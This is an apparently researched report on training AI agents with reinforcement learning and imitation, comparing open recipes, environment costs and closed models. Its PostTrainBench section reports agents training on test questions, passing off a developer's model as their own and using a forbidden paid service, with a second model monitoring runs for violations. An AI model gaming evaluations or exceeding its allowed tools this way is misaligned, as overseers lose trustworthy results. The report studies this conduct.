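Qwen3.6-27B barely improved. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the newer model already being much better. Alibaba may have already trained it on similar tasks, which would have left little for the public recipe to improve.

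The 9-billion-parameter model improved across several harnesses and kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench Lite, it gained 8 to 14 points in three harnesses that the team had not used in training. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. With access to a terminal, its score on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry.

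The team also applied its recipe to 12 other open collections of tasks. Eleven improved Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, to between 21.2% and 28.8%, while the twelfth lowered it to 15.9%. Tmax's own tasks gave the best result, but their lead over the strongest alternatives is within the margin of error. Even SWE-smith, which consists almost entirely of software engineering tasks, brought the model to 27.3%. At this level, outsiders no longer depend on a single source of good environments.

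### OpenThoughts-Agent's experiments on imitation

Raoof and colleagues concentrated on SFT. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments to find out which recorded attempts at a task an agent should imitate. In each experiment, they changed one stage of the process for making training data, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 recorded attempts, and tested it on three benchmarks.

Each fine-tuning run took 160 GPU-hours. Comparing 95 sources of tasks would therefore have used about 15,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, not including the cost of recording the attempts and testing the models. The project had time on several publicly funded supercomputers in Europe and the United States. Groups without such support could not easily have run these experiments, but they can use the results.

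The source of the training tasks mattered most. Scores on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32% depending on the source. Training on software bugs worked best for that test, and training on questions from a computer-help website worked best for Terminal-Bench. Using a language model to make the tasks harder or add constraints didn't reliably help.

Models trained to imitate a compressed version of Zhipu's older GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2% on these benchmarks, while those trained to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9%, even though GPT-5.3-Codex itself scored highest of the five candidate teachers. Longer examples also helped, as removing attempts with fewer than five turns raised the average from 14.5% to 18.0% with the same total number of tokens. A very strong teacher may solve a task so directly that it leaves the student few intermediate steps to copy, though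 the experiments don't establish this.

The team trained the final model by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 of GLM-4.7's attempts. The table compares it with other models trained from Qwen3-32B. The average covers seven benchmarks, including tests of medical record-keeping and financial research.

| Model | Added training | Average | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
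| Qwen3-32B | None | 22.8% | 29.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSWE | RL, 4,500 tasks | 26.7% | 42.2% | 4.9% |
| SA-SWE-32B | RL, 4,500 tasks | 26.9% | 39.4% | 16.2% |
| SERA-32B | SFT, 25,000 examples | 28.1% | 49.4% | 9.7% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | SFT, 18,000 examples | 34.7% | 51.0% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | SFT, 264,000 examples | 40.9% | 41.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | SFT, 100,000 examples | 44.8% | 54.0% | 26.2% |

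### A small RL stage with large effects

Raoof and colleagues tried RL only on an 8-billion-parameter model, because they lacked the computing power for more. They first fine-tuned it on GLM-4.7's attempts at software repairs. They then ran 48 steps of RL on 24 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which took about 46 hours and would cost roughly $2,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Its score on the 100 SWE-bench problems rose from 23.7% to 35.7%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 6.7% to 13.5%.

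They list reproducibility, usability and scaling among the problems with open RL data. A task that depends on a GitHub project can stop working when the project changes, and different projects need different software. The most useful of the eight sources they compared, a set of short programming puzzles that all run in the same environment, avoided both problems.

This source ranked only 85th of 95 for SFT. SWE-smith ranked first for SFT but sixth of eight for RL. A group that chose RL tasks by how well they worked for SFT could therefore choose badly. The puzzles were probably useful because the model succeeded at them about half the time.

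RL made the model more thorough. After training, it made 31% more tool calls and corrected itself more often. It solved 18 of the 100 SWE-bench problems that it had failed before and failed only one that it had previously solved. But this thoroughness eventually led it to deliberate for so long that about 80% of its attempts timed out, and the average reward fell from 0.51 to about 0.14. The team used a version saved before the collapse. Three nearly identical runs gave average scores within about 2 points of each other, so the gain seems repeatable.

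### Imitation against RL

Much of the apparent advantage of imitation (SFT) over RL in the table of 32-billion-parameter models could come from the amount and variety of training data. SFT raised the average by as much as 22 points, and RL by about 4. But the two RL models were trained only on software repairs, with 4,500 tasks each, while the best SFT models were trained on far more examples covering more varied subjects. DeepSWE gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the kind of work it was trained on, but scored lower than before on Terminal-Bench. SERA-32B, trained by SFT on a narrow range of software tasks, has an average nearly as low as those of the RL models.

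For the 8-billion-parameter models, however, SFT on 10,000 examples followed by RL on 5,000 tasks reached an average of 27.9% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 27.4% reached by SFT alone on 100,000 examples. A modest RL stage therefore helped about as much as 90,000 more examples to imitate.

How much each method helps also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-8B rarely succeeded at terminal tasks, and RL without SFT raised its average on the three development benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Ivison and colleagues found that SFT more than doubled this model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite. The same SFT data lowered the newer Qwen3.5-9B's score by up to 10 points, probably because much of the data came from weaker teachers. Even examples from the stronger Qwen3.6-27B didn't help.

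One explanation, from Yao and colleagues, is that SFT teaches an agent individual skills, such as running a test or installing a program, while RL mainly teaches it when to use them. For instance, an agent might learn through RL to look around before acting, or to abandon an approach that isn't working. To test this explanation, they tried to predict from the record of an attempt whether it had succeeded. Predictions based on which skills the agent had used ranked a random success above a random failure about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 74% for predictions based on how it had behaved.

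In another experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same number of SFT examples, one on a narrow set and the other on a varied set. The two scored about the same at first, but the one trained on varied examples scored much higher after RL. This fits the idea that RL needs a model with a broad set of skills. The evidence about behavior is weaker because it is a correlation. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the agent for checking its work, it checked more often but did not score higher. Penalizing the agent for repeating itself did improve its scores.

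### What others built on the releases

Yao and colleagues are also the best example of outsiders using one another's work. They took SFT data from OpenThoughts-Agent, RL tasks from Tmax, a harness from Endless Terminals, and open-source training software. They removed tasks that failed their audit or that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two tries, leaving about 3,500.

Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 5.7% on four terminal benchmarks before further training. Supervised fine-tuning raised its average to 12.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.4%, so each stage contributed about half the gain. The best earlier open model of that size scored 17.8% on the same tests.

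Yao and colleagues also trained the same four Qwen models as Tmax with its algorithm and harness, changing mainly the tasks. With less than 30% of the original tasks, the gains from RL were on average 106% larger than Tmax's on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on version 2.1. These percentages call for some caution because Yao and colleagues took Tmax's scores from its first report instead of repeating the training, and they used a different container system. Also, when a gain is small, even a small absolute improvement can double it.

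However, Ivison and colleagues later confirmed in a more controlled comparison that bad tasks make training less effective. The earlier team had discarded the bad tasks, while Ivison's team repaired most of them. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the unrepaired tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired set. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the scores were 27.3% and 29.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

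Within a few months, a second group found a serious weakness in an open dataset and published a remedy, which the first group adopted. This is strong evidence for the fast-spread view, and it concerns tasks and verifiers, which are especially hard for outsiders to get right according to the held-back view.

### How much the recipes borrow

Tmax relied on two closed models to build its published dataset, using Google's to write the tasks and OpenAI's to repair them. These models supplied exercises and tests instead of answers for the student model to imitate. To test whether the closed models were necessary, Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write, judge and repair 3,100 tasks by itself, then trained it on them. It reached 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gain three-quarters as large as the one from the full dataset.

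A model can make useful tasks for itself because writing a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, it can make a sudoku puzzle by erasing numbers from a finished grid. The result is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the borrowed-model view, because no stronger model wrote the tasks or supplied answers. Ivison and colleagues caution that stronger or weaker models might not benefit in the same way.

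OpenThoughts-Agent borrowed more, since another model, GLM-4.7, generated its 100,000 training examples. But GLM-4.7's weights are free to download, so its developer can't withdraw it. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) also used a teacher model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.2. It built 5,723 environments from guides that people had written for AI agents and shared online, and gave the teacher instructions based on those guides for its attempts. It then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on those attempts, with the instructions removed. That model scored 31.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 4.5 points more than Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which Nvidia had trained on about 85 times as many examples from the same teacher.

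Open agent training depends most on Alibaba's Qwen base models. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 1.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B solved 20.5%, both before any added training. The newer generation therefore scored 19 points higher, about twice the gain from Tmax's training. In Raoof and colleagues' full results, Qwen3.5-9B, as Alibaba released it in February 2026, averages 42.7% on the seven benchmarks. OpenThinkerAgent-32B, with more than three times as many parameters and 100,000 extra training examples, averages only 2 points more.

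All the models that Ivison, Raoof, Yao and their colleagues trained came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Ivison and colleagues say their recipe works across model families, but they tested it only on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Ai2's own Olmo models would provide a much better test of whether the method works without Alibaba's models. The 2025 experiments with random rewards are a reason to run that test, although weak rewards are a less likely explanation here because different task collections gave very different results.

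### The distance to the best closed models

The table shows Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, most of them collected by Ivison and colleagues. The developers and leaderboards used different harnesses, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Parameters | Weights available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 32 billion | Yes | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | No | 29.8% |
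| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | No | 31.9% |
| Tmax-9B | 9 billion | Yes | 33.0% |
| Tmax-27B | 27 billion | Yes | 44.9% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | Yes | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | No | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | No | 73.2% |

So an academic group can train a 9-billion-parameter model to match the small, cheap models that leading developers sell. The best closed models are still far ahead. The GPT-5.5 score was the highest in Vals AI's ranking, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), on 4 June 2026.

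By the autumn, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on version 2.1. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 1 October with 87.6%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 91.4%. Vals AI gave that model 85.0%, so the choice of harness and settings can change a score by about 6 points. That difference is much smaller than the gap between these models and Tmax-9B (29.6%) or Tmax-27B (43.9%).

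These figures don't measure the know-how gap directly, because the closed models are probably far larger and their developers spent much more on every stage of training. Tmax also uses a simple harness and fairly short attempts so that small teams can follow its recipe. The comparison does show that a published recipe and a few thousand dollars of RL don't come close to reproducing a leading agent.

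Terminal-Bench may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the training project with almost the same name, introduced a benchmark built from recordings of terminal sessions that developers had shared online. The best of eight leading models solved 62.5% of its 200 manually checked tasks, and scores correlated only weakly with those on Terminal-Bench. The models were probably too few and too similar to estimate the correlation precisely. Yao and colleagues report that their open training recipe raised Qwen3-8B's score on this benchmark from 9.8% to 23.0%, so the gains extend to tasks based on what people actually do in a terminal.

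The models' scores diverge again on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench released version 3.0, with 74 tasks, because the leading models had solved so many of the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.4% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 33.8%, or about 25 tasks each. Zhipu's GLM 5.2, whose weights are public, scores 5.1%, or about 4 tasks. It ran in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic designed for its own models, which may have lowered its score.

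## Whether environments and computing power keep leading developers ahead

On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the leading closed models solve about six times as many tasks as Zhipu's GLM 5.2. This gap could come from private environments, which would favor the held-back view, or from computing power, which would be compatible with the fast-spread view.

### What leading developers spend on environments

Leading developers build some environments themselves and buy others. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one of these companies, the two-year-old start-up Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. A common product is a copy of a website or office program where an agent can practice without placing real orders or changing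 real records. SemiAnalysis reports that a copied website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which comes to several million dollars.

One of Epoch AI's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex program such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most single tasks cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices per task, a collection the size of Tmax's would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million.

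Estimates of total spending on environments differ greatly. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's purchases of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects them to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. But in September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded in July 2026, gives the highest figure. It puts the leading developers' combined 2026 budgets for RL environment data at well over $10 billion, although elsewhere it gives a similar figure for their data budgets in general. These unaudited figures could all be roughly right, because the first covers existing contracts, the second a plan, and the third several developers' combined budgets.

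Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a reason to pay so much. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, predicts that developers will prefer a small number of carefully made ones. Epoch AI cites the company's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, so a flawed task that cost $200 could waste 12 times its price in computing.

The argument is much weaker for small groups. Tmax's main run cost $3,000 to $6,000 in GPU time and used 8 tasks in each of 500 steps, so each use of a task cost about $1. For a group on that budget, thousands of cheap tasks written by a language model make more sense than a few expensive ones.

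More computing power also lets a developer learn from harder tasks. Epoch AI's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group of 128 has a 92% chance. A developer with enough computing power to run large groups can therefore learn from a difficult task that would be nearly useless to a developer with less.

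Anyone with enough money can buy many environments. Vendors sell some to several developers at once and charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights. But developers have moved more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Vendors struggle most with maintaining quality as they grow. One founder told Epoch AI that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

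Buying environments doesn't guarantee that a company can use them well. Another founder said developers who are behind tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning, because adding examples to a fine-tuning mix is much easier than running RL at a very large scale. This suggests that some companies can afford the tasks but still lack the software and practical experience to make good use of them.

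### Training a model with its own harness

Leading developers also control the harness, which determines what tools the model has, how it must format requests, and how much of a long result it receives. One harness might require the model to edit a file by replacing an exact passage, while another requires a list of changed lines. A model that has practiced thousands of times with one harness will make fewer invalid requests in it and choose more suitable tools.

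Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses keep improving partly because Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 to use Claude Code and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to use Codex. Developers of open models can't prepare for a single harness in the same way, because their users combine any model with any harness.

Hugging Face doesn't measure the advantage, but Tmax's results suggest its rough size. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 16 points on Terminal-Bench Lite in the harness it was trained in and 8 to 14 points in three others. Most of what it learned was therefore useful in other harnesses, though a few points may have depended on familiarity with the training harness. Large models that train for much longer in one harness could become more specialized to it.

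The owner of a popular harness also benefits from seeing what people ask agents to do. Epoch AI notes that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use such data to build training tasks. Open projects have no comparable record of everyday work.

### What the open projects share

Prime Intellect opened a public collection of environments, the Environments Hub, on 27 August 2025. It also offers bounties for new environments, including research tasks and questions from textbooks. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025), worthwhile RL runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars when the hub opened, and most start-ups selling agents used other companies' models instead of training their own. Epoch AI explains that the hub's environments use Prime Intellect's verifiers library, which is lighter than giving every task a container. This lighter setup suits tasks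 that don't need a whole computer.

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv two months later, with Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). OpenEnv addresses the problem that training programs differ in how they expect environments to behave, so a developer may have to write new code to use someone else's environment.

OpenEnv gives all the environments the same three commands, which start a new attempt, send an action, and get the current state. After each action, the environment returns what the model can now see, a numerical reward, and whether the attempt is over. In the word game Wordle, for example, the action is a five-letter guess, and the result shows which letters are correct or misplaced. A calendar task needs different actions, but the training program can run it with the same commands. Some environments also offer their tools through the Model Context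 Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, so an agent can use the same tools in training and in real work.

In June 2026 a committee took over the project. Its members included Nvidia, Prime Intellect and two companies that sell environments, Fleet and Mercor. On 22 October the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body that also hosts the Model Context Protocol. The same day, Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, a program for running agents in isolation. So outsiders can now get much of the connecting software without depending on a single company.

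However, the shared standard doesn't make the tasks public. Fleet can make its products compatible with OpenEnv and still sell them privately. OpenEnv also leaves reward design to the developer. In June, Hugging Face listed an automatic check of environment quality among its future plans.

The maintainers' examples show how much work remains after the connection is made. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task named the exact calendar and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A developer who built only the first kind of task would have trained agents on tasks much easier than real requests.

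The same article describes a project where a model wrote code to paint watercolors. If the rendering program timed out or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, as though the painting were bad. GRPO would then make the model less likely to repeat an attempt that may have been good. The developer, Sergio Paniego, fixed this by leaving such attempts out of the group. In another environment, a model had to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It earned rewards for the bicycle without learning to draw the pelican. Adding a visual judge did not help, because its scores gave that model too little to learn from.

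Two other tools deal with the harness. Microsoft's Agent Lightning lets developers train an existing agent with RL without rebuilding it. Version 1.0 has only 3,500 lines of code, according to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He and Yang, 2026). FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, on Hugging Face's site, covers training open models inside several real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Using several should make a model less likely to rely on the peculiarities of one. These tools let others use the leading developers' method of joint training, but there isn't yet good evidence that they match those developers' results.

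*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes how Gnani.AI, an Indian company outside the group of leading developers, adapted Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has downloadable weights, to English and eight Indian languages. The model has 31.75 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion for each token. RL in four environments made it better at mathematics, science and following instructions. But on questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers it wrote in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because no reward required it to answer in the language of the question.

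In January 2025, DeepSeek had described a similar problem and a language reward that fixed it. Gnani, though a capable team, discovered that it needed such a reward only well over a year later, and then used one in an unreleased version of its model. That version kept to the right language and gained 14.6 points over the original Nvidia model on a set of Indian-language tests, compared with 5.2 for the released version, but it also lost more of its English ability.

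### How far more computing power helps

Until late 2025, outsiders had little public guidance on what would happen if they spent ten times as much on RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this predictable. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of the training. They then fitted this curve to the results:

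$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of answers that are correct after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve looks like a stretched S when computing is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

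Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and both have $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway from 0.20 to its ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway after 1,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours the second recipe leads by 0.35 to 0.33. They are level at 2,000, and at 16,000 the first leads by 0.56 to 0.48. A group with only 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the second recipe, even though it does worse above 2,000.

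The table shows some of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested and their main effects.

| Choice | Comparison | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | DAPO's against the newer CISPO and GSPO | Newer ones raised the ceiling |
| Arithmetic in the final layer | Standard against 32-bit | 32-bit raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Length limit | 14,000 against 32,000 tokens | Longer limit raised the ceiling but slowed early progress |
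| Batch size | Smaller against larger | Larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress |
| Generating rollouts | In batches against continuously | Continuous generation was much more efficient |
| Scaling of advantages | GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a batch-wide version | Little difference |
| Answers per question | 8 to 32, with the same total | Little difference |

The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO, which caps a token's weight in an update but keeps the token, so the model can still learn from it. DAPO's clipping can remove a token from the update once its probability has moved too far. Higher precision reduces the rounding mismatch that contributed to crashes in Ring-Zero.

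These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Even the version with DAPO's objective did about as well in the end. Several of the repairs apparently protect against the same instabilities, so one can make up for another that is missing. The researchers kept them all because a safeguard that seems redundant on one model may matter on another. Higher precision, for instance, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full recipe but helped the larger Llama 4 Scout.

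The study also settles some early-2025 debates, at least for this model. Removing the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made little difference. Three runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so small differences between recipes could be chance.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the results up to 100,000 followed it closely. In the 16,000-hour experiments, a curve fitted to the first half of a run also predicted the second half. In a more demanding test on Llama 4 Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters for each token, the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to about 45,000.

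The small runs helped the researchers choose the recipe, but the forecast of the 100,000-GPU-hour run's score came from the first half of that run. A group making the same forecast would first have to use 50,000 GPU-hours. Gains late in a run also tend to be gradual, which makes them easier to predict. The curve shows performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee equal progress on other work, although scores on AIME 2024 also rose. Khatri and colleagues leave agents that take many actions to future research.

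### The price of finding out

*The Art of Scaling* gives outsiders the results of experiments that few of them could have run. Its training recipe, ScaleRL, mainly combines techniques that other groups had already published, and Khatri and colleagues released the code for fitting the scaling curves. A university group can use the recipe's settings for free and avoid many failed runs.

Repeating the study would cost over $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and GB200s normally rent for more than that rate. Each of the 16,000-GPU-hour experiments would cost $32,000. The researchers excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from their fits because the earliest results were unreliable, and many academic projects use no more than that in total. The teams running such projects can use the published results, but they couldn't easily have produced them or carry out the same study for agents.

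| Run | Model size | GPU | GPU-hours | At $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL | 671 billion | H800 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, after R1-Zero | 671 billion | H800 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| ScaleRL, largest run | 8 billion | GB200 | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| ScaleRL, whole study | Mostly 8 billion | GB200 | Over 400,000 | Over $800,000 |
| Tmax-9B, RL | 9 billion | H100 | 1,500–3,100 | $3,000–$6,000 |
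| Gnani's model, RL | 31.75 billion | – | At least 763 | At least $1,500 |

Gnani's RL run took 763 hours. The table treats this as a minimum because GPU-hours are running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs, the run would have used about 6,100 GPU-hours. The chips also differ, and a GB200 does considerably more work in an hour than an H800. The largest ScaleRL run therefore used more computing power than R1-Zero did, on a model with about one-eightieth of the parameters.

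Outsiders have enough computing power for a useful RL run, but the most thorough public study of how to do RL used almost three times as many GPU-hours as all of R1's training after the base model. Leading developers can run such studies routinely and keep the results to themselves, so their computing power gives them private know-how as well as larger models.

Leading developers don't usually disclose how much of their computing power they use for RL, and Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling RL as thin. Khatri and colleagues cite company statements that OpenAI's RL computing grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI's grew by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current use.

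Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. If 1% of that went to RL runs, it would buy 95 million GPU-hours at $2 each, about 650 times R1's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers far more than RL.

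On these figures, computing power is a larger barrier than the price of environments. Even a $1 billion environment budget would be about 5% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing. A well-funded newcomer could buy good tasks and still be unable to train on them at the same scale. But the two barriers are hard to separate, because extra computing power helps much less without varied tasks that the model can't already solve reliably.

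### What the lag of open-weight models measures

Another estimate of the leading developers' advantage is the time a model with downloadable weights takes to match the best closed one. Sebastian Raschka calculated this from Artificial Analysis' benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

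A three-month lag leaves little time for a method to stay secret, and training time alone could account for much of the delay. But the lag can understate the difference in know-how. If Moonshot trained on a closed model's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, it could match some of that model's scores without knowing how to achieve them independently. Developers can also concentrate on the abilities that well-known benchmarks test, which may be why the lag varies so much by subject.

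Release decisions distort the comparison further. A company may know how to train a better model than the one it gives away, as Alibaba did when it withheld its best weights in early 2026, in which case the lag overstates how far behind its know-how is. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing against their products understates the lead of their best models.

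The measurement also covers only the few companies that can afford to train the strongest open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the weights don't include Moonshot's training environments, its failed runs, or the reasons for its choice of settings. For a university group or a small company, a better measure of know-how is how much its own training improves a model. Tmax added 9 points to Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but almost nothing to the score of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

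## Whether AI agents can supply the missing expertise

Practical experience is the kind of know-how that papers convey least well. A group that lacks this experience could have a coding agent do the training, much as Tmax had existing models write its tasks. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this approach in *PostTrainBench* (March 2026). Their team included two of the academics who had checked the RL results of 2025.

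### Ten hours with one GPU

In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test to improve it on, a single H100 GPU, internet access and 10 hours. It gets no starter code, data or suggested method. It may score its model on the test at any time, but it must not train on the test questions or submit a different model. With four base models and seven tests, a full evaluation takes 28 runs.

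In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a programming test. It found a public dataset, filtered out test questions, and started training on 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later, the command timed out with the training 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and trained again. The resulting model scored 37.3%, up from zero. The Claude usage cost $4.62. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated how long the first round of training would take before starting it.

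The overall score is a weighted average, in which test $i$ has a weight of

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{tuned}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the untrained models, and $s_i^{\text{tuned}}$ is the average score of the versions their developers tuned and released. Closing the whole gap between the two on any one test therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The table compares these models with those trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March.

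| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
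| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (21.4%) were close behind. The same agent's score typically varied by about 2 points between evaluations, so the order of the top three is not reliable.

Opus 4.6 closed a little over a third of the gap, but as with some of the gains reported in 2025, much of that could have come from putting answers in the right format. On the science test, the untrained models scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their overall score to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than that, but its lead came entirely from the test of function calls, which are requests to a software tool. On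 the other six tests combined, it scored slightly lower than the untrained models given examples.

In three cases, a model trained by an agent scored higher than the developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calls, compared with 67% for Google's version. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. In the third case, the scores were 33% and 31% on the science test, a difference within the margin of error for 448 questions. The developers used far more computing power, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent could train for one test without preserving the model's other abilities.

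### Why the results say little about RL

Every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only Anthropic's models tried RL. They always used GRPO after an initial round of SFT, with a simple check of the final answer as the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used RL in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Sonnet 4.6 scored only 16.4% overall, so using RL more often did not make it a better trainer.

SFT was a reasonable choice with one GPU and 10 hours, since short RL runs had also gained little in 2025. As a result, though, PostTrainBench mostly measures skill at SFT, the part of the work that outsiders already found easiest.

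Some agents also broke the rules. They trained on test questions, submitted a developer's finished model as their own, or used a paid service that the instructions had ruled out. Rank and colleagues had another model inspect the runs, and they assigned the untrained model's score to any run in which it found a violation. In one round of checks, this model raised 23 flags for training on test material, 12 of them against Opus 4.6, which had made 84 runs. Some violations may have been mistakes, because the site that hosts the function-calling test labels the test questions as training data.

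A team with no specialist would struggle with this. A model that has memorized the test looks like a success, and to detect the memorization, the team would need some of the expertise it was trying to replace.

### What happens when an agent gets more experience

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, tested whether experience was what the agents lacked. They first examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, in 900 of which the agents had started training. Agents often ran several rounds of training, but from one round to the next they changed the algorithm, the source of the data or the sequence of stages only 2.1% of the time. Otherwise they adjusted details such as the learning rate. The initial choice of method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started with SFT on all the model's weights, while Codex usually trained only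 a small set of them.

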